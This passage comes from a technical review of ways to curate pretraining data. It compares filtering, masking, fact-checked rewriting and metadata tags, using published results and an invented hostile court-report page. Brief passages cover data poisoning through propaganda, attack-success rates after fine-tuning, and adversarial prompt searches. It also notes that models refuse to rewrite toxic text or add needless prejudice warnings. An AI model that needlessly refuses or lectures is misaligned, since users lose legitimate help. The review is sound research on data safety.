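Researchers tested whether filtered models could tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed together. The models could identify text as medical but struggled to make finer distinctions within medicine. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) kept dangerous biology in the training data and marked it with a special token. Refusals were more selective when the model still knew more about the subject.

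As with toxicity, the hostile generalisation on the burglary page may consist entirely of common words, such as the group's name, "crime" and "always". Deleting such sentences would still leave a model with the vocabulary to write new ones, so a curator shouldn't expect anything like a 7,000-fold slowdown.

### When a passage doesn't come out cleanly

Deletion can turn accurate text into a false statement. Suppose a page says, "The prosecutors had asked for ten years. The brothers, [hostile phrase], got six. They will appeal." If a filter deletes the middle sentence, "they" refers to the prosecutors, and the model learns that the wrong side will appeal. A placeholder would at least show that something is missing, and loss masking would keep the brothers in the model's context. Before deleting a sentence, a curator could check whether the next one starts with a pronoun and, if so, use a mask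 instead.

Quotations cause similar trouble. If a filter deletes a threat that a judge read out in court but keeps the judge's remark about it, the remark may seem to refer to the text before the threat.

Sometimes the hostile word is the subject of the sentence, as in "The [slur] got six years." Deleting the slur leaves "The got six years", and deleting the sentence loses the fact. Masking the slur keeps the fact, but trains the model to predict the prison term after a slur, so it may not produce the term when a user asks about "the defendant".

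Replacing the slur with "defendants" would solve the problem, but that is rewriting, which has its own risks. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of abusive text in Tatar, deleting toxic words did better than one rewriting model on one dataset and about as well on another. Commercial language models removed the abuse but often changed too much of the original, and human editors did better than any of the software.

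None of the three operations can correct framing by selection, as when a site republishes only the court reports that involve one ethnic group. Deletion may even make this harder to notice, because without its hostile commentary the site looks like ordinary court news.

### Effects on knowledge, bias and sources

None of these experiments tested whether a model remembers a page's facts after a curator removes the hostility around them. The medical studies come closest, because they measured damage to a neighbouring subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison between document filtering and placeholders. The table shows its results for models with about a billion parameters when each method removed 20% of the tokens.

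| Measure | Document filtering | Token filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in loss on medical questions | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Rise in loss on biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Medical text needed to undo the filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge, but it also did more than twice as much damage to biology knowledge. Both methods damaged medical knowledge about three times as much as biology knowledge, and their ratios were also close at the three smaller model sizes. Rathi and Radford's results were more favourable to token filtering. However, Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the methods to do equal medical damage, so the ratios are only a rough comparison. The results suggest that cutting spans from a mixed page does not automatically protect the facts next to them.

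Removing or masking the hostile passages would probably reduce bias by weakening the link between crime reporting and hostility. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 court reports that the model couldn't tell apart continued with a hostile generalisation. If a filter deletes or masks 45 of those 50 continuations, the probability of a hostile one falls from 5% to about 0.5%. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and the closest measurement, Wang and colleagues' toxicity scores, covers only open abuse.

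The position of a hostile passage may affect how a model treats fringe sources. A model learns from a masked passage only by using it to predict later text. If the burglary article ends with the generalisation and the press complaint, almost nothing follows them, so masking them would have nearly the same effect as deleting them. The Daily Stormer's recommended format puts commentary before and between long quotations from real journalism, so the model would have much more text to predict after the masked commentary.

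That arrangement might teach the model that hostile sites often quote accurate reports, which would help it judge the burglary page fairly. It might also teach the model to treat hostile commentary as a normal introduction to the news. Wang and colleagues' recognition test can't show whether either would happen, because it used individual comments that cited no sources.

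## Rewriting the page to keep the facts

Rewriting can save a fact when neither deletion nor masking leaves a clean sentence. The curator has a language model rewrite all or part of the page to keep the facts and drop the framing, and gets back complete sentences with the prison terms still in them. However, the model may omit, change or invent facts, and a fluent rewrite shows no sign of the error.

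### Rewriting with a claim check

A careful rewrite takes four steps:

1. A model lists every checkable claim on the page and notes who made it, if the page attributes it to someone. A curator or a search tool then marks the claims that outside evidence supports.
2. A model restates the supported claims as ordinary prose, with instructions to drop the framing and add nothing.
3. A second model lists the claims in the new text and matches them against the first list.
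4. Software sends back any draft with a missing, changed or added claim, and rejects the page if the next draft fails too.

Suppose the invented burglary article makes 20 claims worth keeping, 18 in the court reporting and two in sentences that join a fact to hostile framing. One of these sentences reads, "The brothers, [hostile phrase], got six years." The claim to extract is that the court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison. The table shows how the check would treat five possible drafts.

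| Draft | Problem | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison. | None | Keep it |
| The brothers received long prison sentences. | The number is missing | Ask for a draft that states the term |
| The court sentenced the brothers to sixteen years in prison. | The number is wrong | Correct it from the list |
| The court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison for a string of burglaries. | The page mentions one burglary | Remove the addition |
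| The gang got six years in prison. | "Gang" is new and loaded | Restore "brothers" |

Precision and recall can be calculated for claims as they are for flagged text. If a draft of the whole page keeps 17 of the 20 claims, omits two, changes one and adds one, its recall is 17/20, or 85%. The draft makes 19 claims, so its precision is 17/19, or 89%. A curator needs both figures because a rewriter could get perfect precision by keeping a single claim, or perfect recall by copying every claim and inventing others.

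Comparing the rewrite with the original can't reveal a false claim that was already on the page, because both versions contain it. For example, "News organisations did not report the trial" is calm and grammatical but false. The evidence check therefore belongs in the first step. For the burglary article, following the link to the news agency's report would be enough to remove the press complaint from the list.

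Rewriting without such a check leaves many false claims in place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that unchecked rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the claims planted to shape a model's beliefs.

### Dropping the framing or explaining it

A neutral rewrite drops the framing. Recontextualising keeps some of it and explains why it is harmful or wrong. On the burglary article, the two could look like this:

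| Original passage | Neutral rewrite | Recontextualised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joined sentence | The court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison. | The court sentenced the brothers to six years in prison. The article added an insult about their ethnicity. |
| Hostile generalisation | Nothing | The author blamed a whole ethnic group for the burglary. The conviction of a few people can't support that. |
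| Press complaint | Nothing | The author alleged that news organisations had hidden the trial, although a news agency had reported it. |

The neutral version is shorter and easier to check, since every sentence should match a claim on the list. But a model trained on it learns nothing about how hostile writers use court reports. A model does learn this from the recontextualised version, which may help it recognise such pages, much as exposure to toxic text helped OLMo recognise toxicity.

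Recontextualising also has drawbacks. The explanations are new claims that need checking. They also keep the name of the ethnic group close to mentions of crime and abuse, and the model trains on that association even in sentences written to condemn it.

### Generative Data Refinement on 4chan posts

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested neutral rewriting at Google DeepMind, using posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racist and sexist abuse. They picked 100,000 threads at random and took a message and a reply to it from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rewrote every pair.

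The team used a single prompt to have the model list any true facts in the messages, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrite the messages in neutral language. The model was also told to preserve the facts and the colloquial flavour and to add no opinions of its own.

After Gemini rewrote the posts, their mean Perspective API toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. By this measure, they were no more toxic than the 100,000 online conversations that the team had Gemini invent from scratch for comparison, which scored 0.14. The scores don't measure how toxic the output of a model trained on the rewritten posts would be.

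To test whether the rewriting had kept the facts, the team made a quiz from 5,000 of the extracted questions. They trained a smaller model, Gemini Flash 8B, on the rewritten messages, and it answered 92% of the questions correctly. The model did worse before this training, so it evidently learned something from the messages. The 92% score is still a poor measure of how many facts the rewriting lost.

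Gemini wrote the quiz and the rewrite in the same response. If it overlooked a fact, it wrote no question about it and was probably less likely to keep it in the rewrite. Suppose some posts contain 100 facts, and Gemini lists 60 of them and keeps 57 of those in its rewrite. A quiz on the 60 would suggest that 95% of the facts survived, but the true figure could be as low as 57%.

The comparison also leaves out the most useful baseline, a second model trained on the raw posts. Jiang and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained checkpoint, which shows that the rewritten text contains information but not how much the rewriting lost. If the second model had scored 93%, the rewriting would have lost almost nothing that the quiz covered, while a score of 99% would have indicated a larger loss.

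Some of the questions were also easy to answer without reading any posts. One asked which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu (Denny's), and another asked whether people generally consider California's weather good (yes). A quiz about one local burglary trial would be much harder to pass using only general knowledge.

### What the rewriter did to individual claims

The published examples show problems that neither the toxicity scores nor the quiz would reveal. In one, a user claims that England has "49% leftists" and that none of them voted for Brexit. The rewrite removes the insults but states that 49% of voters in England identify as left-leaning and that none of them voted for Brexit, so an absurd claim now reads like a survey result. The team had told Gemini to preserve true facts, but it had to judge which facts were true using only its own knowledge.

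The quiz has the same weakness. One user predicted that a mining tax would drive multinational companies to move their operations to Africa. Gemini turned this prediction into a question about where multinational mining companies operate now, with "Africa" as the answer.

In another exchange, a user accuses someone of wanting foreigners to swarm the country and destroy its national identity. The rewrite has the user tell that person, "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration". The person accused of welcoming immigration now appears to worry about it. A claim check would catch this only if its list of claims recorded who held each view.

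On a mixed page, the same kind of mistake could attribute the fringe author's opinion to the judge. The curator should therefore keep the speaker's name with every quotation and leave the quoted words unchanged.

### The company-facts experiment

Jiang and colleagues ran a second experiment that, unlike the first, included a model trained on the raw text. They used an earlier Gemini model to invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive and a named successor. They treated the successor's details as private and everything else as public. They generated the test questions from these records with a fixed rule, rather than having the rewriter write them as in the first experiment.

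They then trained copies of a small Gemini model on three versions of the data: one raw, one run through a commercial tool that redacts personal information, and one rewritten by Gemini. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Facts | Raw data | Redacted data | Rewritten data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Private | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

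The model trained on rewritten data kept 78% of the public-fact score of the model trained on raw data (0.25 against 0.32) and recalled none of the private facts. This is the study's best evidence that rewriting can separate wanted from unwanted information in the same record, although it also reduced recall of the public facts.

The zero for redaction is less informative than it looks, because the tool removed people's names whether or not they were private and so destroyed the answers to many of the public questions. A more precise tool would have done better. This one worked like a filter that deletes a whole joined sentence because of one phrase.

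A curator shouldn't copy the method directly, because the rewriter removed private facts by replacing them with false ones. In one record, Samuel Chen was due to take over Anantara Consulting, and the rewritten record names Isabella Rodriguez instead. The team had told the model to use specific replacements and no placeholders. That protects privacy, but it would put an innocent person's name in a news story about a court case.

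### SafeWeb and Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) recontextualised web pages on a much larger scale. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to rewrite those that scored from 1 to 3. The resulting collection, SafeWeb, contains more than 100 billion tokens.

Most of the prompts called for material for middle school students, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The model had to keep the ideas in the original, explain why sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read out of context. That last rule would make a court report hard to write, because a sentence that quotes a threat is alarming on its own.

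The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. They taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it a little further on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can weaken refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after the mathematics training. The table shows this rate with two measures of general ability.

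| Training data | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Pages scored 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Whole package | 8.4% | Not given | Not given |

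Rewriting accounts for only part of the headline result, a fall of 30.4 points from 38.8% to 8.4%. Adding rewritten pages brought the rate 5.2 points below that of raw data. The refusals and moral lessons lowered it by another 13.6 points, and the remaining 11.6 came with the rest of the package, which includes a tag that marks harmful text.

Rewriting looks better when compared with training on only the safest pages. Training only on pages that scored 0 made the model comply with more harmful requests, and adding the rewritten pages cut the compliance rate by 10.2 points. Maini and colleagues argue that a model has to see sensitive subjects to learn how to handle them. However, the test measures compliance with harmful requests, not bias.

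Of the nine benchmarks, TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, comes closest to measuring whether the facts embedded in pages were kept. Its score fell from 35.2% on raw data to 33.0% with rewritten pages, even though the average across all nine rose. The 2.2-point drop could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the rewriter kept the general ideas and dropped names and dates.

The burglary article would not have qualified for rewriting. Under the scoring instructions, conspiracy theories get a 4 and hate speech gets a 5, and each page takes the highest score that applies. The press complaint alone would put the article at 4. Maini and colleagues turned pages with those scores into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned such dialogues into moral lessons. The model would have learned not to write hostile articles about burglars, but the verdict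 and the prison terms would probably have been lost.

### The Duluth postcard

The main example of rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* starts with a web page about a postcard. According to the caption, the postcard shows the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the Black victims hanging and a third on the ground. The caption adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States.

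In the rewrite, a child tells a parent about a postcard "from a long time ago" that showed "some people hanging from trees". The parent explains that these were lynchings, a painful part of the country's history, and links them to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The conversation continues beyond the printed excerpt.

| Detail in the caption | In the rewritten excerpt |
| --- | --- |
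| 1920 | "A long time ago" |
| Duluth, Minnesota | Missing |
| Three victims | "Some people" |
| The victims were Black | Missing, though the parent mentions racism |
| Such postcards were popular souvenirs | Missing |

The excerpt also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. Later parts of the conversation may restore some of the details, so the excerpt can't show that the full rewrite lost them. But a model trained on the excerpt would learn that lynchings were wrong without learning that one took place in Duluth. The caption was a short, factual description of a terrible event and contained no hateful framing. Leaving it unchanged would have preserved all the details.

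The team had struggled with omissions from the start. Its first prompt asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the results often skipped critical information. A second prompt produced wordy text that still left out key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better, and the team based its final prompts on that one. This suggests that when a prompt emphasises caution, the output will omit facts unless the prompt also specifies which ones must stay.

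### How often rewriters lose or invent facts

Many developers rewrite web pages for a different reason. They are running short of good text and want to make poor pages useful. Their work provides the largest measurements of how faithfully models rewrite, although few of the pages are likely to be mixed.

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes REWIRE, a method that prompts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to treat each web page as a draft. The model first identifies the page's purpose, then writes an improved version meant to be at least as long. The method lets it fill gaps and expand on points, so it can add knowledge that the page never contained.

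One REWIRE example started as a spam page of random words, with phrases about inserting Excel files into OneNote scattered through it. REWIRE turned it into a confidently worded guide with three methods and numbered steps. Another page promoted surgery without blood transfusions as a way to save money. In rewriting it, the model added a reasonable claim of its own, that such surgery lowers the risk of complications from transfusions.

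REWIRE selects rewritten pages with a quality classifier and does not filter them for truth. The classifier's scores for the rewritten pages correlated only weakly with the quality scores of the originals (rank correlation 0.18). This is useful for rescuing badly written pages, but it also means that a page with almost no information can yield a polished rewrite. That fits the earlier finding that text rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scores higher for educational value.

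The resulting models were nevertheless more accurate. At seven billion parameters, adding rewritten pages to good raw text raised the score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. Scores on a set of knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. These tests cover widely documented subjects, and a 70-billion-parameter model has learned enough about them to improve a weak page. It would have learned nothing about a local burglary trial, so any missing details it filled in on a page about one would be guesses.

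In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small models, with one billion or four billion parameters, to rewrite pages faithfully instead of relying on a prompt. Training rewarded the rewrites for being well written, for staying close to the original in meaning and structure, and for being at most 25% longer. Yu and Xiong then used a model to check whether the rewrites of 30,000 pages kept the key points of the originals.

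The trained rewriter preserved 95% of the key points. It omitted up to 92% fewer key points than REWIRE and than WRAP, an older method that prompts a model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia. In a separate test, describing the rewards in an ordinary prompt barely improved the models trained on the rewritten text. A curator with many pages to rewrite may therefore do better to train a small model than to keep refining a prompt.

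Even when 95% of claims survive rewriting, many pages lose or change at least one. If each of the 20 claims in the burglary article had an independent 5% chance of being lost or changed, all 20 would survive only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The check also covers only points from the original, so it would miss a new claim like the one about transfusions.

Rewards for keeping the original structure don't suit a model that converts a page into another format, such as questions and answers. For this case, Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a small model to judge whether each new version was faithful to the original page, and rewarded the rewriter for faithful versions.

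The judge agreed with a larger model's labels 95% of the time. A rewriter trained with this judge can learn to exploit its mistakes, so the final claim check should use a different model.

Errors are also common when a model writes new documents inspired by real ones. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model judged 10,000 documents from each of two such collections. It found factual errors in 15.1% of documents from the smaller collection and 8.7% from the larger one. Both rates were higher than for real web data. About a third of the documents in each collection made no claims the model could rate, and among the rest, the error rates were 23% and 13%. A rewriter working from the original page should do better because it has less to invent.

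### Removing abuse without removing the meaning

Research on single comments shows why one instruction can't maximise both safety and fidelity. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems that rewrite toxic comments. One classifier labelled each rewrite as toxic or non-toxic, and another model scored how closely its meaning matched the original's, out of 100.

| Rewriter | Rated non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
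| --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 89.4 |

DetoxLLM removed as much abuse as the human writers but lost more of the meaning. YOPO stayed closest to the original partly because it left more of the abuse in. The comparison is a little unfair to DetoxLLM because its developers trained it on different data.

The human score of 77.3 shows that higher similarity isn't always better. An insult is part of what a comment means, so removing it should lower the score. Similarly, a good rewrite of a joined sentence on a mixed page should change the attitude but keep the exact number of years. Unlike a single similarity score, a list of claims makes it possible to distinguish a change in attitude from a change in the number of years.

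Yu and colleagues also note that general-purpose models often refuse to rewrite toxic text, or restructure all of it when a small change would do. A curator needs a rule for refusals, such as deleting the text. Otherwise the most hostile pages might pass through unchanged.

### The rewriter's own bias and style

A rewriter has to decide which words count as framing, and it may do so inconsistently. Yu and Xiong warn in *RePro* that rewritten data may reflect the biases of the model that produced it. Language models given political personas have shown different sensitivity to hate speech depending on which side it targets. A rewriter with a similar bias could change "the gang" to "the defendants" for one ethnic group and keep "the gang" for another.

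To test for this, a curator could swap the name of the ethnic group in an article, have the model rewrite both versions, and compare the results. If the model removes a phrase from one version, it should remove it from the other. The rewrites should also be about the same length and keep about the same number of claims.

Recontextualising adds the rewriter's opinions by design. In the Duluth example, the parent explains what causes lynchings and how people ought to treat one another. Entman's definition of a frame includes both, so the rewrite replaces one frame with another. Most people would prefer the new frame, but it comes from the model, and a collection of 100 billion tokens repeats that model's framing many times.

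Rewriting can also make text more uniform. In tests for *RePro*, a model given an ordinary prompt tended to write shorter, summary-like pages and strip out formatting. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words in samples of equal length. Raw web text had the most, followed by REWIRE's pages, then Wikipedia-style rewrites and two other kinds of synthetic text.

How much variety is lost depends on the instructions. In the 4chan experiment, the rewritten messages shared about as few word pairs with one another as the originals did, while the conversations Gemini invented overlapped about three times as much. For each rewrite, Gemini had a real message to follow and the team had asked it to keep the colloquial flavour, but it still turned a furious reply about electric motors into "I disagree with your assessment."

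A plain style does little harm to a court report. The greater risk is that the same phrases recur across millions of rewritten pages. If a rewriter ends every story about an ethnic group with a reminder not to generalise, a model could learn to add the reminder whenever someone mentions the group. Users from that group would then repeatedly see warnings about prejudice in answers to harmless questions.

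### Rewriting only the joined sentences

The computing power needed is another reason to limit how much text a model rewrites. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, at worst, rewriting a dataset takes about a third of the computing power of a full training run on it. The developer only has to do this once and can reuse the rewritten dataset for later models. Using a smaller model as the rewriter can also reduce the computation. In a test on removing personal information, training on 10,000 examples made Gemini Flash 8B better at the task than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

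REWIRE needed about 88,000 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, to generate 100 billion tokens. At that rate, a 400-token page takes about 1.3 seconds of processor time, and a billion such pages take about 40 years. Yu and Xiong report that their small rewriter was up to 87 times faster. These figures don't include extracting and checking claims, which would require more passes over each page.

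In the burglary article, the 240 tokens of court reporting are already accurate and neutral, and the 120 tokens of pure framing can be deleted. Only the 40 tokens of joined sentences need rewriting. Rewriting those instead of the whole article would cut generated text by about 90%.

Rewriting only the joined sentences would also protect the facts. If each rewritten claim has a 5% chance of error, rewriting all 20 gives a 64% chance of at least one error. Rewriting only the two claims in the joined sentences lowers that to about 10%, and a curator can check two claims far more thoroughly than 20.

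Leaving the copied reporting untouched also lets deduplication match it to the news agency's original and remove the extra copy. If a model rephrases the reporting, deduplication no longer finds the match. For the site that republished only the 500 court reports about one ethnic group, fully rewriting the pages would make all 500 duplicates look like new articles, and the group's share of the collection's court reports would stay at 18% instead of returning to 10%.

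## Tagging the page with its source or its faults

A metadata tag is a piece of text or a special token that states where a page came from or what is wrong with it. Unlike a rewrite, a tag leaves the page's words alone, so it can't drop or change the prison terms. The model still trains on the hostile phrases, but the tag is meant to control when the model repeats them.

### How a tag works

A developer who puts a tag at the start of a page adds it to everything the model reads before each token. The loss on the 400 tokens of the invented burglary article becomes

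loss = −[ln p(token 1 | tag) + ln p(token 2 | tag, token 1) + … + ln p(token 400 | tag, tokens 1 to 399)]

Developers often mask the tag's own tokens, so the model learns to use the tag as a clue but not to write it.

The clue helps most when two sources look alike. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 court reports that the model couldn't tell apart continued with a hostile generalisation, so the model gave that continuation a probability of 5%. Suppose 100 of the reports, including all 50 hostile ones, came from the fringe site and the other 900 came from the news agency. With a tag for each site, the model can learn separate probabilities:

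- **After the fringe site's tag:** 50 of 100, or 50%.
- **After the agency's tag:** 0 of 900, or about 0%.
- **With no tag:** 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%.

Someone using the finished model can therefore get different text by starting the prompt with a different tag. Without a tag, the probability is 5%, the same as if the developer had never tagged anything. Anyone who uses the fringe site's tag will get hostile text far more often than that.

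The table shows three ways to tag the burglary article. Round brackets contain the tags, and square brackets stand for parts of the article.

| Kind of tag | What the model reads |
| --- | --- |
| Site address | (Site: the fringe site's address) [court reporting] The brothers, [hostile phrase], got six years. [hostile generalisation] [press complaint] |
| Page-level quality label | (Quality: low) [court reporting] The brothers, [hostile phrase], got six years. [hostile generalisation] [press complaint] |
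| Harmfulness tag on hostile spans | [court reporting] The brothers, (harmful text starts) [hostile phrase] (harmful text ends), got six years. (harmful text starts) [hostile generalisation] [press complaint] (harmful text ends) |

Tagging a page with its address takes no extra work, because web crawls already record it. A quality label requires a classifier that scores whole pages. The third kind of tag requires labels for individual passages, which will include the mistakes that current labelling software makes.

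### Tagging each sentence as good or bad

Training a model on tagged text is called conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used it to reduce toxic output. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" token before the acceptable ones and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the good token.

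The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The same classifier assigned both the tags and the scores, so the test could not detect hostility that the classifier misses. In the burglary article, the classifier would probably put the good token before the press complaint, and prompting the model with that token would then produce similar complaints along with harmless text.

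Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better before each sentence than before a whole document. This is encouraging for mixed pages.

Discarding the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, a common test of language understanding. Conditional training slightly improved that score. Models that switched to conditional training on tagged text halfway through, or for the last tenth of training, stayed more toxic than those that had tags throughout.

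The tagged models remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out toxic text, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds. After those rounds, the tagged model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one.

### Tagging pages with their address

Tags may also help a model retain facts when most of its training text is worthless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with details such as birth date, university and employer. They estimated how much of this information each model stored per parameter.

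In one experiment, the facts in each useful biography appeared 100 times in the training data. These biographies made up only an eighth of the training tokens. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared even once. The junk reduced the model's storage of useful facts by a factor of up to 20, but by only a factor of two when a special token marked the start of every useful biography. With the token and 300 appearances, the model stored as much as it had with 100 appearances and no junk.

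The junk biographies looked just like the useful ones, much as a fringe site's copy of a court report looks like the agency's. But "useful" in this experiment meant repeated, whether or not a statement was true. A conspiracy claim on hundreds of fringe sites would therefore count as useful, while a local court report that appears once would count as junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers put a site's name before every page so the model could learn which sites are rich in knowledge. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-Training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real web pages. Its method, MeCo, adds the site's address for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training.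 Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string of characters. The average was still 56.7%, so the benefit apparently came from knowing which pages belonged together rather than from the addresses themselves. The benefit shrank when the team kept only the most common addresses and marked the rest "unknown". A small fringe site would be marked "unknown" and share that tag with thousands of unrelated sites.

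*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of tag on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Putting the full web address before each page helped. When tested with five worked examples in the prompt, the model needed only 60 billion training tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Tagging pages with a quality score from 3 to 5, or with their topic and format, made no clear difference. MeCo also showed no benefit over ordinary training, possibly because the data, model and test software differed from those in the original MeCo study.

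In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. The table shows average scores on nine tests, again with tags used only during training.

| Tag before the page | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% |
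| Quality score with two digits | 47.3% |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% |

The differences are about one percentage point at most, and using the full address and the detailed quality score together gave no lasting benefit over either alone. The quality scores measured educational value, and the collection had already excluded pages with low scores, so these experiments show little about how a "low quality" label would affect a model's handling of hostile pages.

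On a mixed page from a fringe site, the full address may include a hostile headline, because the part after the site's name often summarises the article. A curator could avoid this by tagging the page with only the site's name, or with a random string in its place.

Fan and colleagues also put tags at the end of the page, where the model had to predict them. Three-level quality scores raised the average to 47.1% there, though they had not helped at the start. For mixed pages, an end label such as "accurate report with hostile commentary" would train the model to classify the page from its text. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would not help with steering, because the tag comes after the text it would need to influence.

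At least one developer has used source tags in a released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training example with a line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. At first, the developers trained the model to predict this line as well as the text. Later they left the line out of the loss, assuming the model had learned to use it. Gao and colleagues had left their tags out of the loss from the start because training the model to predict them slightly lowered test scores.

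### Steering the finished model

MeCo models still responded to web addresses after a final training phase without them. Gao and colleagues put the address of either 4chan or Fact Monster, a trivia site, before test questions and measured the share of correct answers.

| Address before the question | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday knowledge | Science with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
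| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The 4chan address lowered every score by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The model had the same knowledge in all three conditions, so the address changed how well it used that knowledge. Wikipedia's address also made the model's output several times less toxic than an ordinary model's with no address.

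Fan and colleagues found a way to strengthen the effect. For each new token, their software runs the model once with the tag and once without it, then combines the scores that the model gives every possible next token:

combined score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

The model ignores the tag when γ is 0, uses it normally when γ is 1, and exaggerates its effect when γ is larger. GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of health prompts 9.1 out of 10 when the model used a tag for health articles and a γ of 1.5, up from 8.0 without the tag. A large γ can also make the model write false statements. With a fashion-blog tag and a γ of 4, it wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

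A negative γ steers away from the tag. In the example with the two sites, the hostile generalisation had a probability of 50% with the fringe site's tag and 5% with no tag. If we treat every other continuation as a single alternative, a γ of −1 gives

(0.05 × 0.05 / 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.05 / 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.3%

That would be a large reduction, but Fan and colleagues did not try it on hostile text. It would also make everything else typical of the fringe site less likely. If the site publishes a lot of crime reporting, the model might leave out accurate details about crimes along with the abuse.

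### When nobody supplies a tag

Most people type a question without saying what kind of website the answer should resemble. A model trained only on tagged text handles such questions poorly. Gao and colleagues compared four training schedules, testing each without web addresses.

| Training schedule | Average on ten tests |
| --- | --- |
| No addresses | 55.7% |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3% |
| Addresses on 90% of the text, mixed with 10% plain text | 56.4% |
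| Addresses for the first 90%, then plain text | 56.7% |

A small amount of plain text was therefore enough to prevent the drop. If a curator used only pages from trusted sources in the final phase, the model might learn to treat an untagged prompt as a sign of trusted text. That could reduce hostile continuations, but these experiments didn't test it.

The benefit of addresses can also depend on the length of the prompt. In Fan and colleagues' first study, the model trained with addresses beat the ordinary one by 1.1 points with five worked examples in the prompt. Without the examples, the difference was only 0.2 points, and the model trained with quality scores did 0.9 points worse than the ordinary one.

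In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from grammar rules, choosing one of two rule sets at each of five levels, which gave 32 combinations. Half of the training strings had a tag identifying the rules that produced them. The team then gave each model the beginnings of untagged strings and counted how often it completed them grammatically.

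| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without tags | Tags for three levels | Tags for all five levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed tags had not learned to recognise the rules from a few symbols, apparently because the tags had usually provided that information. They caught up when the prompts were longer, and the model with tags for three levels did slightly better than the one without tags. Artificial strings are much simpler than web pages, and there was nothing close to a drop from 81% to zero in the tests on real text.

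If the pattern carries over to mixed pages, a tagged model would do better with a pasted article than with a short question, because the whole burglary article provides 400 tokens of evidence about what kind of page it is, while a question that asks only whether the press hid a burglary trial provides about ten.

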